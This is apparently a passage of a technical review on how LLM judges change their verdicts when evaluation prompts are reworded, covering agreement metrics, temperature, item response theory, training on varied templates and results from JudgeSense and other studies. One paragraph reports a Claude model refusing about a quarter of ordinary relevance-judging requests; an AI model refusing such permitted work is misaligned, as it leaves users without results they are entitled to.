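$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k^2 + q_k^2) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

Suppose the probabilities of yes and no are (0.9, 0.1) under wording A and (0.7, 0.3) under wording B. Agreement across wordings is $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$. Repeat agreement is 0.82 under A and 0.58 under B, which averages 0.70. The difference is $0.66 - 0.70 = -0.04$, which matches the formula's $-\frac{1}{2}(0.2^2 + 0.2^2)$.

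Both templates need repeats because the difference depends on which one is repeated. With repeats of A alone, it would be $0.66 - 0.82 = -0.16$. With repeats of B alone, it would be $0.66 - 0.58 = +0.08$, as if rewording made the evaluator more consistent.

The expected difference is zero only if the two wordings produce identical probabilities, which is unlikely for a real evaluator. With enough data, almost every evaluator would show a statistically significant effect, so the size of the effect matters more than whether it differs from zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat losses below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, though they chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

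#### Why a noisy evaluator can look stable

Suppose that at temperature 1 an evaluator says yes 60% of the time under template A and 40% of the time under template B. Agreement across wordings is 0.48 and repeat agreement is 0.52, so the measured loss is only 0.04. At temperature 0 the same evaluator always picks its more likely label, yes under A and no under B. Agreement across wordings is then 0, repeat agreement is 1, and the loss is 1. The change in wording reverses the evaluator's more likely label in both cases, but at temperature 1 random sampling hides most of the effect.

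More generally, with two labels and an average repeat agreement of $R$, the expected loss can't exceed $2R - 1$. The largest possible loss is 0.20 at $R = 0.60$ and 0.80 at $R = 0.90$. A loss near zero is therefore weak evidence of robustness when repeat agreement is low.

For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues publish results with repeat agreement below 0.90 but draw no conclusions from them. They chose 0.90 after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect of wording. The cut-off is a convention, and it could bias the results because it filters them by repeat agreement, which is part of the difference being measured. Their pooled conclusions stayed the same when they ran the analysis without the cut-off.

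### Separating wording, answer order and chance

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) extends the repeat baseline to many prompts and to the order of the answers. It begins with two imaginary judges. One picks at random under every prompt, while the other always picks answer A under half of the prompts and always picks B under the rest. Both choose A half the time overall, but only the second judge's choices depend on the wording.

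Let $P_X$ be the list of verdict probabilities under prompt $X$, and let $\bar p$ be its average over prompts. The probability that two calls with independently chosen prompts disagree splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{1 - \|\bar p\|^2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \|P_X\|^2\right]}_{\text{within a prompt}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|P_X - \bar p\|^2}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

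where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squares and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. With two equally likely prompts, the between-prompt part is exactly half of the loss that $\Delta\text{JSS}$ measures. In the example with a loss of 0.04, it is 0.02.

For pairwise judging, Feng and colleagues run every prompt with the answers in both orders. This lets them separate disagreement due to wording, answer order, the interaction between those two, and chance variation between calls. Wording and order interact if, for example, one wording makes the judge favour the first answer more strongly than another wording does.

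#### The bias from too few repeats

A natural way to estimate the wording effect is to count verdicts under each prompt and see how much the proportions vary. With few calls, those proportions will differ by luck even if the wording has no effect. For $K$ prompts, two answer orders and $R$ calls for each combination, the inflation is on average

$$\frac{K-1}{2KR}\,U_{\text{call}}$$

where $U_{\text{call}}$ is the part of disagreement due to chance. The estimate goes wrong because squaring an observed proportion in effect counts each call as agreeing with itself. Feng and colleagues remove the bias by comparing only distinct calls.

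One test of the correction used prompts that were labeled as different in the data but had identical text, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per combination, the uncorrected estimate was 0.0406 and the corrected one was −0.0053. An estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance, even though the true quantity can't be negative.

The correction can change which judge looks more robust. On one set of 50 items, the uncorrected estimates of sensitivity to rewording were 0.025 for a Qwen model and 0.019 for a Gemma model. The corrected estimates were 0.005 and 0.018, so Qwen went from looking more sensitive than Gemma to looking less sensitive. This reversal is well supported for those 50 items but less certain for new ones, because the interval that allows for a different choice of items just includes zero.

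#### What temperature does to the measures

Feng and colleagues also found the hidden sensitivity described above in real models. When they lowered a Qwen judge's temperature from 1 to 0, the chance part of disagreement fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the wording part rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected wording estimate was about 0.055 at both temperatures because its bias fell by about as much as the wording effect rose. Agreement between single calls under different prompts rose from 0.57 to 0.71, which would have made the judge look more robust. Further tests on 320 new items and 24 new prompts confirmed the increase in the wording effect.

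A robustness test should run the evaluator at the temperature it will have in actual use. If that temperature is high, a second test at temperature 0 can reveal sensitivity to rewording that random sampling obscured.

### Measuring a judge like an exam

Item response theory is a set of statistical models that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to judges that give ratings. They assume each text $j$ has an underlying quality $\theta_j$ that stays the same whatever the prompt. Under prompt version $p$, the probability that the text scores at least $k$ is

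$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring $k$ or more. The slope $\alpha_p$ sets how sharply the judge separates texts on either side of the threshold. Suppose a text has quality 1 and the slope is 2. With a threshold of 0.5, its chance of scoring $k$ or more is 73%. If a stricter wording raises the threshold to 1.5, the chance falls to 27%.

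Choi and colleagues compare the original prompt with three variants: one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. For each version, they group the texts by score and measure how much quality varies within the groups:

$$\bar V_p = \frac{1}{|K_p| - 1}\sum_{k \in K_p} \text{Var}(\theta_j \mid Y_{pj} = k)$$

where $K_p$ is the set of scores the judge used. The consistency measure $C_V$ is the standard deviation of $\bar V_p$ across versions divided by its mean, and the researchers regard values up to 0.10 as acceptable. They also compute marginal reliability,

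$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_j) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_j^2]}$$

where $\hat\theta_j$ is the estimated quality and $\sigma_j^2$ is the uncertainty in that estimate. They look for a value of at least 0.70. A high $C_V$ with an acceptable $\rho$ points to the prompt as the main problem, while a low $\rho$ suggests the judge can't tell the texts apart well under any version.

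None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. When they judged images, their $C_V$ values ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, well above the limit, but $\rho$ was between 0.80 and 0.96. Choi and colleagues take this to mean that the judges order images reliably once the prompt is fixed. That order may still be wrong, because the judges' ratings of images had almost no correlation with human ratings.

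This approach can separate two causes of unreliable scores, but $C_V$ does not directly measure changed verdicts. If a new wording lowered every score by one point, the groups would still contain the same texts and $C_V$ would be zero. Only one of the three variants is a rewording in the strict sense, and $C_V$ has no repeat baseline. The method also applies only to ratings, so it can't assess pairwise choices.

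### Stability is not accuracy

An evaluator that always answers A is perfectly stable. Suppose A is correct for half the items in a test. Then, whatever the wording:

- accuracy is 50%, so the spread is zero;
- raw agreement and repeat agreement are both 1; and
- $\Delta\text{JSS}$ is 0.

The evaluator's verdicts carry no information about the items, and tossing a coin would be just as accurate on average. Kappa is undefined in this case, which can serve as a warning, because observed and expected agreement are both 1 and the formula becomes 0/0.

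Bellibatlu and colleagues check for this problem by computing the entropy of the verdicts, $-\sum_k f_k \log_2 f_k$, where $f_k$ is the share of verdicts with label $k$. An evaluator that always gives the same answer scores 0 bits, and one that splits its verdicts evenly between two labels scores 1 bit. No evaluator in their study scored close to 0. They also leave refusals out of the agreement rate, because an evaluator that refused every item would otherwise score a perfect 1.

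Real evaluators can be consistently wrong in less obvious ways. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose reliability on repeated tests was above 0.95 even though both strongly favoured one position. Every pair was shown in both orders, so a judge with no positional preference would pick each position half the time, but Qwen picked its preferred position about 69% of the time.

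Making an evaluator more consistent can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on how its verdicts are used. Feng and colleagues combined four votes per item, using two prompts and both answer orders. A judge that always picks the first answer it sees produces a 2–2 tie. Lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of such ties from 19% to 39%. The same change lowered estimated accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when a tie meant no decision, and raised it by 8.0 points when a coin toss settled ties. Neither effect was statistically clear on its own, but the difference between them was.

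### Testing whether varied training helps

The main question for a trained evaluator is whether training on many prompt formats makes it more accurate under new wordings. Answering this takes four measurements, because an evaluator trained on a single format and another trained on many must each be tested on both seen and unseen wordings. The figures below are invented.

| Training | Accuracy, seen wordings | Accuracy, unseen wordings | Drop |
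|---|---|---|---|
| Single format | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| Many formats | 82% | 80% | 2 points |

The drop shrinks by 8 points, but unseen accuracy improves by only 6. The other 2 points come from lower accuracy on seen wordings:

$$(84 - 74) - (82 - 80) = (80 - 74) + (84 - 82) = 6 + 2$$

A paper that reported only the drop in performance from familiar to new wordings would overstate the benefit of training on varied prompts. In an extreme case, the drop could shrink solely because training made the evaluator worse under familiar wordings.

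The better choice depends on how often users will change the prompt. If a fraction $u$ of prompts have unseen wordings, the expected accuracy is $84 - 10u$ with single-format training and $82 - 2u$ with training on many formats. The two are equal at $u = 0.25$, so in this example varied training is more accurate if more than a quarter of prompts have unseen wordings.

#### Keeping the comparison fair

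**Every cell should use the same test items.** Singh and colleagues found that nearly all the judges they trained on one question set lost accuracy on questions that weren't in the training data. If the unseen wordings were tested on new questions, the measured drop in accuracy would include the effect of the new questions as well as the effect of the rewording.

**The models being compared should also get the same amount of training.** If a developer presents each of 10,000 labelled examples under ten templates, the result is 100,000 training prompts, and any improvement could come from the extra training. To avoid this, the developer can show each example once, under a randomly chosen template, or train the single-format model for longer. Sadrieh and Štefánik did the latter in their study of ordinary language tasks, using the same examples and matching the number of training steps. The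 single-format model still did worse than the models trained on varied prompts, so extra steps alone did not explain the benefit.

**Seen accuracy should be measured on a template that both evaluators trained on.** If the single-format evaluator trained on template 1, the varied training set should include template 1 too. Otherwise, a difference in seen accuracy may only mean that one template is easier. The single template could also be unusually good or bad, so it helps to train several single-format evaluators, each on a different template.

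Some studies, such as *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), cover only part of this design. That study used one template to train 12 models to draw random samples from a distribution described in the prompt, then tested them on altered prompts, including one that gave the parameters as JSON (a structured data format) and one with an irrelevant sentence about the weather. Every fine-tuned model did better with the worst version of the prompt than the same model without fine-tuning did with the best version, so the improvement didn't depend entirely on the training prompt. But the study didn't train any models on many templates, so it can't show whether varied training would have helped more, and its task was not evaluation.

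### Choosing the held-out templates

No evaluator in the comparison should be trained on a held-out template. The template should also not be used to choose settings or decide when to stop training, since either would indirectly adapt the evaluator to it. It still needs the usual checks for equivalence.

Unseen templates can also be too similar to the training ones. If "Which answer is better?" is in the training set, "Which response is better?" is hardly a new wording. A stricter test holds out a whole type of rewording, such as every template with a changed sentence structure. Feng and colleagues grouped their 48 prompts into four types: word choice, syntax, discourse and the order of clauses. They used the groups to check that their temperature result didn't depend on one type of change, but the grouping would also suit a training study.

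The held-out templates might be harder to follow than the training ones, which would lower accuracy even if familiarity made no difference. Researchers can solve this by rotating the templates, so that each one is used for training in some runs and held out in others. Running the untrained model on both sets is a check that takes less compute, and any gap it shows can't be the result of training.

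It also helps to test every item under every template. In JudgeSense, each item appears under only one pair of templates, so different pairs have different items. Bellibatlu and colleagues can measure how much verdicts change within a pair, but they can't tell which template is most stable, because an apparent difference could come from the items. Their margins of error also don't cover wordings outside their fixed set of templates. To draw conclusions about rewording in general, researchers need to use many templates from a clearly described source and account for the choice of templates in their margins of error.

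### Counting independent evidence

If a test includes the same item under two wordings, in two answer orders and with repeats, the verdicts on that item are related, so a thousand verdicts may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones. Treating them as independent makes the margin of error too small. The standard remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole items at random, with all their verdicts, and recalculates the result each time.

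The items themselves may be related. The 250 relevance items in JudgeSense come from only 50 search topics, and an evaluator that finds one topic confusing may be unstable on all five of its items. For $m$ results with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, a rough estimate of the number of independent results is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\bar\phi}$$

If the five items on a topic had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide as much information as about 1.7 independent items, and all 250 would provide as much as about 83. The real correlation was evidently weaker, because when Bellibatlu and colleagues resampled whole topics and source documents instead of items, their intervals barely widened and no conclusion changed.

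Related models cause the same problem. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so three of them with the same weakness are not three separate pieces of evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula above, the panel was worth only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. These are correlations between errors, not reactions to wording, but both could have the same causes.

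JudgeSense includes 25 judges from eight developers, and seven of the judges come from one developer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues treated the judges as independent, the average loss from rewording was clearly above their 0.02 threshold on all four tasks. When they grouped the judges by developer, the standard errors were about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large, and the average loss was clearly above the threshold on only two tasks.

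## How far general-purpose models change their verdicts when instructions are reworded

How often a general-purpose model changes its verdict when instructions are reworded depends mainly on the kind of answer it must give. In JudgeSense, when the model chose between two labels, rewording the prompt changed about 3 to 6 more verdicts in every 100 than repeating the same prompt did. When the model rated texts from 1 to 5, rewording changed about 18 more in every 100.

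### Results from 25 judges

Bellibatlu and colleagues took their 880 items from existing human-labelled datasets. In the factuality task, the judge decided whether a statement was true. In the other tasks, it rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, picked the more relevant of two medical passages, or picked the better of two chatbot answers. All the judges ran at temperature 0 except Claude Opus 4.7, which does not accept a temperature setting.

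The "loss" below is how much less often a judge agreed with itself across two wordings than on identical prompts. The averages leave out results from judges that were too inconsistent on identical prompts.

| Task | Judges in the average | Average loss | Clearly above the 0.02 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 0.045 | No |
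| Relevance | 24 | 0.034 | No |

The last column treats models from the same developer as related evidence. A "no" means the true average could plausibly be below 0.02, not that rewording has no effect. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

The averages hide large differences between judges. On coherence, the loss ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B, a gap of 0.270. A typical judge's best and worst tasks differed by only 0.146, so the choice of judge can matter at least as much as the choice of task. The withdrawn first version of JudgeSense reached the opposite conclusion, but it covered only three models, all from Anthropic.

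Small differences between judges are weak evidence that the judges really differ, because 36 of the 87 usable results for a single judge on a single task were smaller than the test could reliably detect.

Rewording may also affect whether a judge answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the requests in the relevance task, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet's missing verdicts might have matched its others or differed, so Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated that its agreement across wordings could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746. They excluded this result from the average.

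### Why ratings change more than choices

A five-point scale gives a judge more ways to change its answer than a two-point scale does. To measure this effect, Bellibatlu and colleagues converted each coherence rating to "high" (4 or 5) or "low" (1 to 3), and the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. Coherence was still the least stable task, but its loss was now about 1.3 times that of factuality, down from three times.

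Most ratings that changed moved by one point. Gemma 4 31B, for example, gave the same rating under both wordings for 84.8% of summaries, but its quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises small changes lightly, was 0.941.

Binary answers can also hide the effect of rewording. If a judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another, it answers yes both times at temperature 0. On a five-point scale, a similar shift might turn a 4 into a 3. The small losses on relevance and preference could therefore mean that judges are steady on those tasks, or that two labels are too few to reveal the effect of wording.

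Coherence was also the task on which the judges were least accurate. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the human rating for 45.2% of summaries, whereas always answering 4 would have matched 34.8%. The human rating was a rounded average of three people's scores, so an exact match was hard. Many summaries may fall between two scores, in which case a small change in the wording of the instructions could raise or lower the rating.

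### Larger and newer models

Comparing three sizes of Qwen 3 is the clearest test of whether larger models are more stable, because all three come from the same developer and generation. The table shows their losses and those of some other models. A dash means the result was missing or the judge was too inconsistent on identical prompts.

| Judge | Factuality | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
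|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.060 | – | 0.032 | – |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.042 | – | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.044 | 0.272 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.100 | 0.298 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.016 | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.030 | 0.180 | 0.036 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.018 | – | −0.008 | – |

Qwen 3 did not consistently improve when its size was quadrupled. On relevance, the middle model had the smallest loss, and the largest did no better than the smallest. However, only the largest model judged identical prompts consistently enough to give a usable result for coherence.

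Gemini improved between versions on all four tasks. The improvement appears to be real, because the newer model's ratings matched across wordings 84.0% of the time, compared with 68.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its low coherence loss alone would be weaker evidence, since the model repeated its own rating only 90.2% of the time and such noise can hide the effect of wording.

Newer models aren't always steadier, though. Llama 4 Scout lost about as much as the older Llama 3.1 8B on coherence (0.330 against 0.332) and more than twice as much on preference. Models of different generations also differ in size and training, so Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about the effect of age.

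JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models, and the researchers dropped three flagship models because of their cost. None of the judges they tested is among the strongest models available in December 2026. Results for the newer judges suggest that low sensitivity to wording is achievable, at least for choices between two labels, but Claude Opus 4.7, a capable recent model, still changed many of its ratings when instructions were reworded.

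### The same judge inside an agent harness

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through direct requests to Anthropic's API and through an agent harness, which is software that manages a model's prompts and tool use so that it can work as an agent. The measured loss was 40% to 86% smaller in the harness, depending on the task, but Haiku had not become more stable.

| Claude Haiku 4.5 on coherence | Direct request | Agent harness |
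|---|---|---|
| Agreement on identical prompts | 0.998 | 0.684 |
| Agreement across wordings | 0.792 | 0.560 |
| Loss from rewording | 0.206 | 0.124 |

In the harness, Haiku's ratings changed more often, both when the prompt was identical and when it was reworded. Agreement fell further on identical prompts than on reworded ones, so the gap between the two shrank.

The harness sent items in batches of fifty, and the researchers could not set the temperature in it. Either difference could have made the verdicts noisier. The noise also depended on the task. On factuality, Haiku's agreement on identical prompts fell only from 1.000 to 0.910. Later versions of Sonnet and Opus, run only in the harness, were also much less consistent on coherence than on factuality. Only Haiku has results under both conditions, so the evidence is limited, but it is a good reason to test a judge inside the software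 that will run it.

### Five wordings on 12 datasets

Subasic and colleagues tested five models as judges: GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL. Each model judged 12 datasets of dialogues, summaries and answers to questions, using an original prompt and four paraphrases, with the temperature close to 0. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how closely each model's verdicts agreed across the five wordings, corrected for chance.

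| What the judge assessed | Answer scale | Lowest model | Highest model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply interesting? | Yes/no | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Is the reply good overall? | Yes/no | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Is the reply specific to the conversation? | Yes/no | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Is the reply understandable? | Yes/no | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Does it answer the question correctly? | 1–5 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
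| Does the evidence support it? | 1–5 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| General quality | 1–10 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Does it convey the same content as a reference? | 1–5 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

Kappa averaged 0.40 overall when the researchers reworded the prompt at a temperature near 0. When they ran the same prompt five times on 100 examples per model, kappa was 0.89. Raising the temperature to 0.7 with that prompt lowered kappa to 0.39, so rewording reduced agreement about as much as the higher temperature did.

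No model was stable on every task, so a good result on one task is a poor guide to the same model's stability on another. Kimi-K2.5 had a kappa of 0.90 when it checked answers against evidence but only 0.15 when it judged whether replies were understandable. For gpt-oss-120B, kappa was 0.85 on correctness and 0.15 on whether replies were interesting.

#### The two headline figures

Subasic and colleagues write that agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.24, but the values in their table average 0.40. They don't define the 0.24 figure, which probably includes disagreement between different models as well as between wordings. They also report averages of 0.21 for yes/no tasks and 0.28 for the others, which give 0.25 when weighted by the number of test set-ups. Their table compares each model only with itself, and its corresponding averages are 0.34 and 0.46.

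The 0.89 baseline comes from comparing each model with itself, so it is fairer to set it against the 0.40 average. The drop from 0.89 to 0.40 is still large, but using 0.24 would overstate the effect of rewording.

Some of the paraphrases also changed the criteria, most clearly in the general-quality prompts. Leaving out that row raises the average only to 0.41, so these changes don't explain the low agreement on the other tasks.

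Differences in how the prompts defined the scale may explain more. Every prompt about correctness or supporting evidence described all five scores. Some prompts about shared content did too, but others described only 1 and 5, leaving the scores in between undefined. Agreement was higher on the fully defined scales, but their questions were also more factual, so the definitions may not be the reason.

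#### Comparing the results with JudgeSense

A kappa of 0.40 looks much worse than the losses of 0.03 to 0.06 on JudgeSense's two-label tasks mainly because the measures differ. On the yes/no tasks in the study by Subasic and colleagues, the original prompt's verdict matched the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time. If the paraphrases departed from the majority as often as the original did, any two wordings would disagree on at most about 11% of replies.

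Kappa could still be low if one label was much more common than the other, for example if most replies were understandable. JudgeSense, by contrast, has equal numbers of true and false statements. The two studies are therefore compatible on binary tasks. Most verdicts stay the same when the instructions are reworded, but the rarer label may be unreliable.

Verdicts are less consistent on longer scales. In 41% of those cases, the five wordings produced no majority score, and the original prompt matched a majority score only 44% of the time. A single prompt on such a scale would often give a score that most of the other wordings did not.

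#### Changes in rankings

Subasic and colleagues also had a judge compare four systems under all five wordings, using 100 examples per task. The number of changes varied widely:

| Task | Average Kendall's tau | Comparisons with a different winner | Rank positions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quality, everyday dialogues | 1.00 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Dialogue quality, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 1 of 4 | 10% |
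| General quality, persona-based dialogues | 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 10% |
| Summary quality | 0.64 | 2 of 4 | 40% |
| Correctness of answers | 0.18 | 3 of 4 | 43.3% |

On correctness, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to last, depending on the prompt. The choice of prompt could therefore have changed which system came first in a benchmark. It is hard to tell how serious this is without knowing the gaps between the systems' scores.

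#### Evidence on OpenAI models

GPT-4o had an average kappa of 0.42 across wordings. To see whether a newer model would do better, Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with GPT-5.1's on 400 examples. The two models agreed well on objective tasks (a kappa of 0.82) but poorly on summaries (0.25). The researchers take this as a sign that newer models are still sensitive to wording. However, they measured agreement between the two models, not how often GPT-5.1 changes its own verdict when the prompt changes.

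In a small direct test by Yagubyan, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged ten pairs of answers 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and answer pair. Even if these cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that 25% rate would run from about 9% to 49%. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the wording was not the only difference. The answer pairs were deliberately close in quality, so some majorities could have changed by chance. The test suggests that wording can matter for these models but gives little indication of how much.

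### Why averages can stay the same

Other results make judges look robust. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, asked three models to mark short answers as correct or incorrect, given the question, the right answer and the source passage. They compared the verdicts with human labels for 1,288 answers. Changing the words of the prompt had little effect on the correlation:

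| Judge | Original prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.653 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.750 | 0.765 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.847 | 0.854 |

The researchers conclude that phrasing has minimal impact. They also cite the low variance of the correlations, but that figure includes other changes, such as removing the passage or the six worked examples, some of which had larger effects than rewording. Without the examples, Mistral's correlation rose to 0.795.

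The differences of up to 0.02 that Subasic and colleagues found are equally small, yet many of their judges' individual verdicts changed.

How many verdicts can change behind a steady correlation depends on how high the correlation is. Suppose half the items deserve a yes, and a judge says yes to half of them under either wording. Its correlation with the correct labels is then

$$r = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

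so its error rate is $(1 - r)/2$. If two wordings have the same $r$ but cause errors on entirely different items, the number of changed verdicts is the sum of the two sets of errors:

$$\text{largest share of changed verdicts} = 2 \times \frac{1 - r}{2} = 1 - r$$

Up to 15% of verdicts could change with a correlation of 0.85, and up to 55% with a correlation of 0.45. In either case, it's also possible that none would change, if the judge made the same mistakes under both wordings.

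A high correlation that stays unchanged is therefore reasonable evidence that the verdicts are stable. In the study by Ho and colleagues, it limits how much Qwen 2.5 72B's verdicts could have changed, although the exact limit depends on how evenly the labels were split. The correlations in the study by Subasic and colleagues were only 0.42 to 0.49, low enough that many verdicts could have changed. The formula is only a rough guide for that study because its human scores weren't yes/no labels.

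The tasks also differ in difficulty. A judge that can see the right answer usually only has to decide whether a short phrase means the same thing. Qwen's correlation with human judgments was 0.899 for numerical answers but 0.352 for answers about someone's job, where the judge had to decide, for example, whether to accept "actor, screenwriter, film director" when the reference said only "actor". Rewording the instructions would probably matter most in such cases. Ho and colleagues tested only one rewording and did not report how often individual verdicts changed, so their results can't confirm this.

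### Does rigid scoring create the problem?

Some reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the software that marks the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They marked the replies with conventional methods, which looked for an answer in a fixed format or compared the probabilities of the answer options. They compared this with asking another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each reply matched the correct answer.

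The marking method sometimes greatly affected how much scores varied between prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional marking, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemini marked the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent, with an average correlation between templates of 0.92 instead of 0.30.

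Better conventional software could do the same. On mathematics problems, where the software recognised equivalent expressions, rankings were almost equally consistent under both methods. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of rigid marking.

Their human checks support that conclusion but also show that some sensitivity remains. People marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect, while for the other 27%, correctness changed with the template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that figure was 48%.

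Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this research varies the prompts given to the models being tested, whereas JudgeSense varies the instructions given to the judge that marks their answers. People who replace rigid software with a judge still need to know how stable the judge is. The two conclusions are compatible because Hua and colleagues did not reword their judge's instructions. They got nearly identical results on ARC-Challenge when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but this tested the choice of judge rather than the wording of its prompt.

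The criticism of rigid marking could still apply to JudgeSense, which counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement. Comparing identical prompts removes some of this effect, but not when one wording produces more unreadable replies than the other. How much this matters depends on the task:

- **Coherence:** no judge had more than 0.8% unreadable replies, and most had none. Rigid marking can't explain an average loss of 0.181.
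- **Factuality:** most judges again had no unreadable replies, so marking is unlikely to explain the average loss of 0.057.
- **Relevance and preference:** several judges had between 5% and 11% unreadable replies, which is more than the average loss on either task. Part of the measured loss may come from formatting.

### Does reasoning help?

If a judge reasons before giving a verdict, the verdict might depend more on the responses being judged and less on incidental features of the prompt. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with three small Qwen 3 models, each with reasoning on and off. The models compared pairs of responses from RewardBench, using the same prompts in both modes.

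Reasoning made the 4B model much more accurate on difficult comparisons. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8% on hard chat questions and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning problems. On easy chat questions, its accuracy was already above 95% and rose by only one percentage point. Reasoning also barely improved the smallest model's accuracy on hard chat and safety questions, where it stayed below 50%.

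The researchers then made changes that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the answers or adding an irrelevant sentence, and measured how often the 4B model kept its verdict:

| Change | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Adding that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Naming the supposed source of an answer | 91.2% | 93.2% |
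| Mentioning a demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Making the worse answer longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

The judge was more consistent when it used reasoning, whichever change was tested, but none of the changes reworded the instruction. Part of the improvement may also come from less random variation, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.6 with reasoning and 0.7 without it. They did not measure how often the judge's verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated.

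JudgeSense can't show whether reasoning would reduce these losses, because Bellibatlu and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it and asked only for the verdict. Its results therefore mostly describe judges that answer immediately. The results from Jayarao and colleagues make it plausible that reasoning would help. A proper test would give the same judge reworded instructions with reasoning on and off, and also measure how often its verdicts agree in each mode when the prompt is repeated unchanged.

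## What training on a single prompt format does to an evaluator

Developers often fine-tune an evaluator on one prompt template, and users then change the template. The training may tie the model's judging ability to the template's wording, so that accuracy falls when the wording changes. But it may also teach the criterion so thoroughly that wording matters less than before training. There is evidence for both effects, though much of the evidence for a fall in accuracy comes from changes larger than a rewording.

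### How a template becomes part of what the model learns

The loss in supervised fine-tuning depends only on the prompts in the training data. If they all share one template $t_0$, two evaluators that behave identically under $t_0$ have the same loss, even if one fails under every other template. Nothing in the training data separates the judging task from surface features of the template, such as its opening phrase or where it lists the labels.

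Several kinds of evaluator could reach the same low loss:

| What the model has learned | New wording, same criterion | New criterion |
|---|---|---|
| To follow judging instructions | Accurate | Accurate |
| To judge well when the prompt resembles $t_0$ | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| To apply the trained criterion under any instruction | Accurate | Wrong whenever the criteria disagree |

An evaluator of the last kind would pass a test of robustness to rewording. But if a user changed the criterion in the ice prompt to "Prefer the shorter answer", it would still choose answer A, even though B is shorter. A good test of a trained evaluator therefore includes some instructions that should change the verdict.

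A toy model shows how training could produce a drop. Suppose the log-odds of a correct verdict under template $t$ are $a + b\,c(t)$, where $c(t)$ is 1 for the training template and 0 for a completely unfamiliar one. Here $a$ is judging ability that works under any wording, and $b$ is ability that depends on the template.

1. In training, $c(t)$ is always 1, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(a+b)$ and depends only on the sum.
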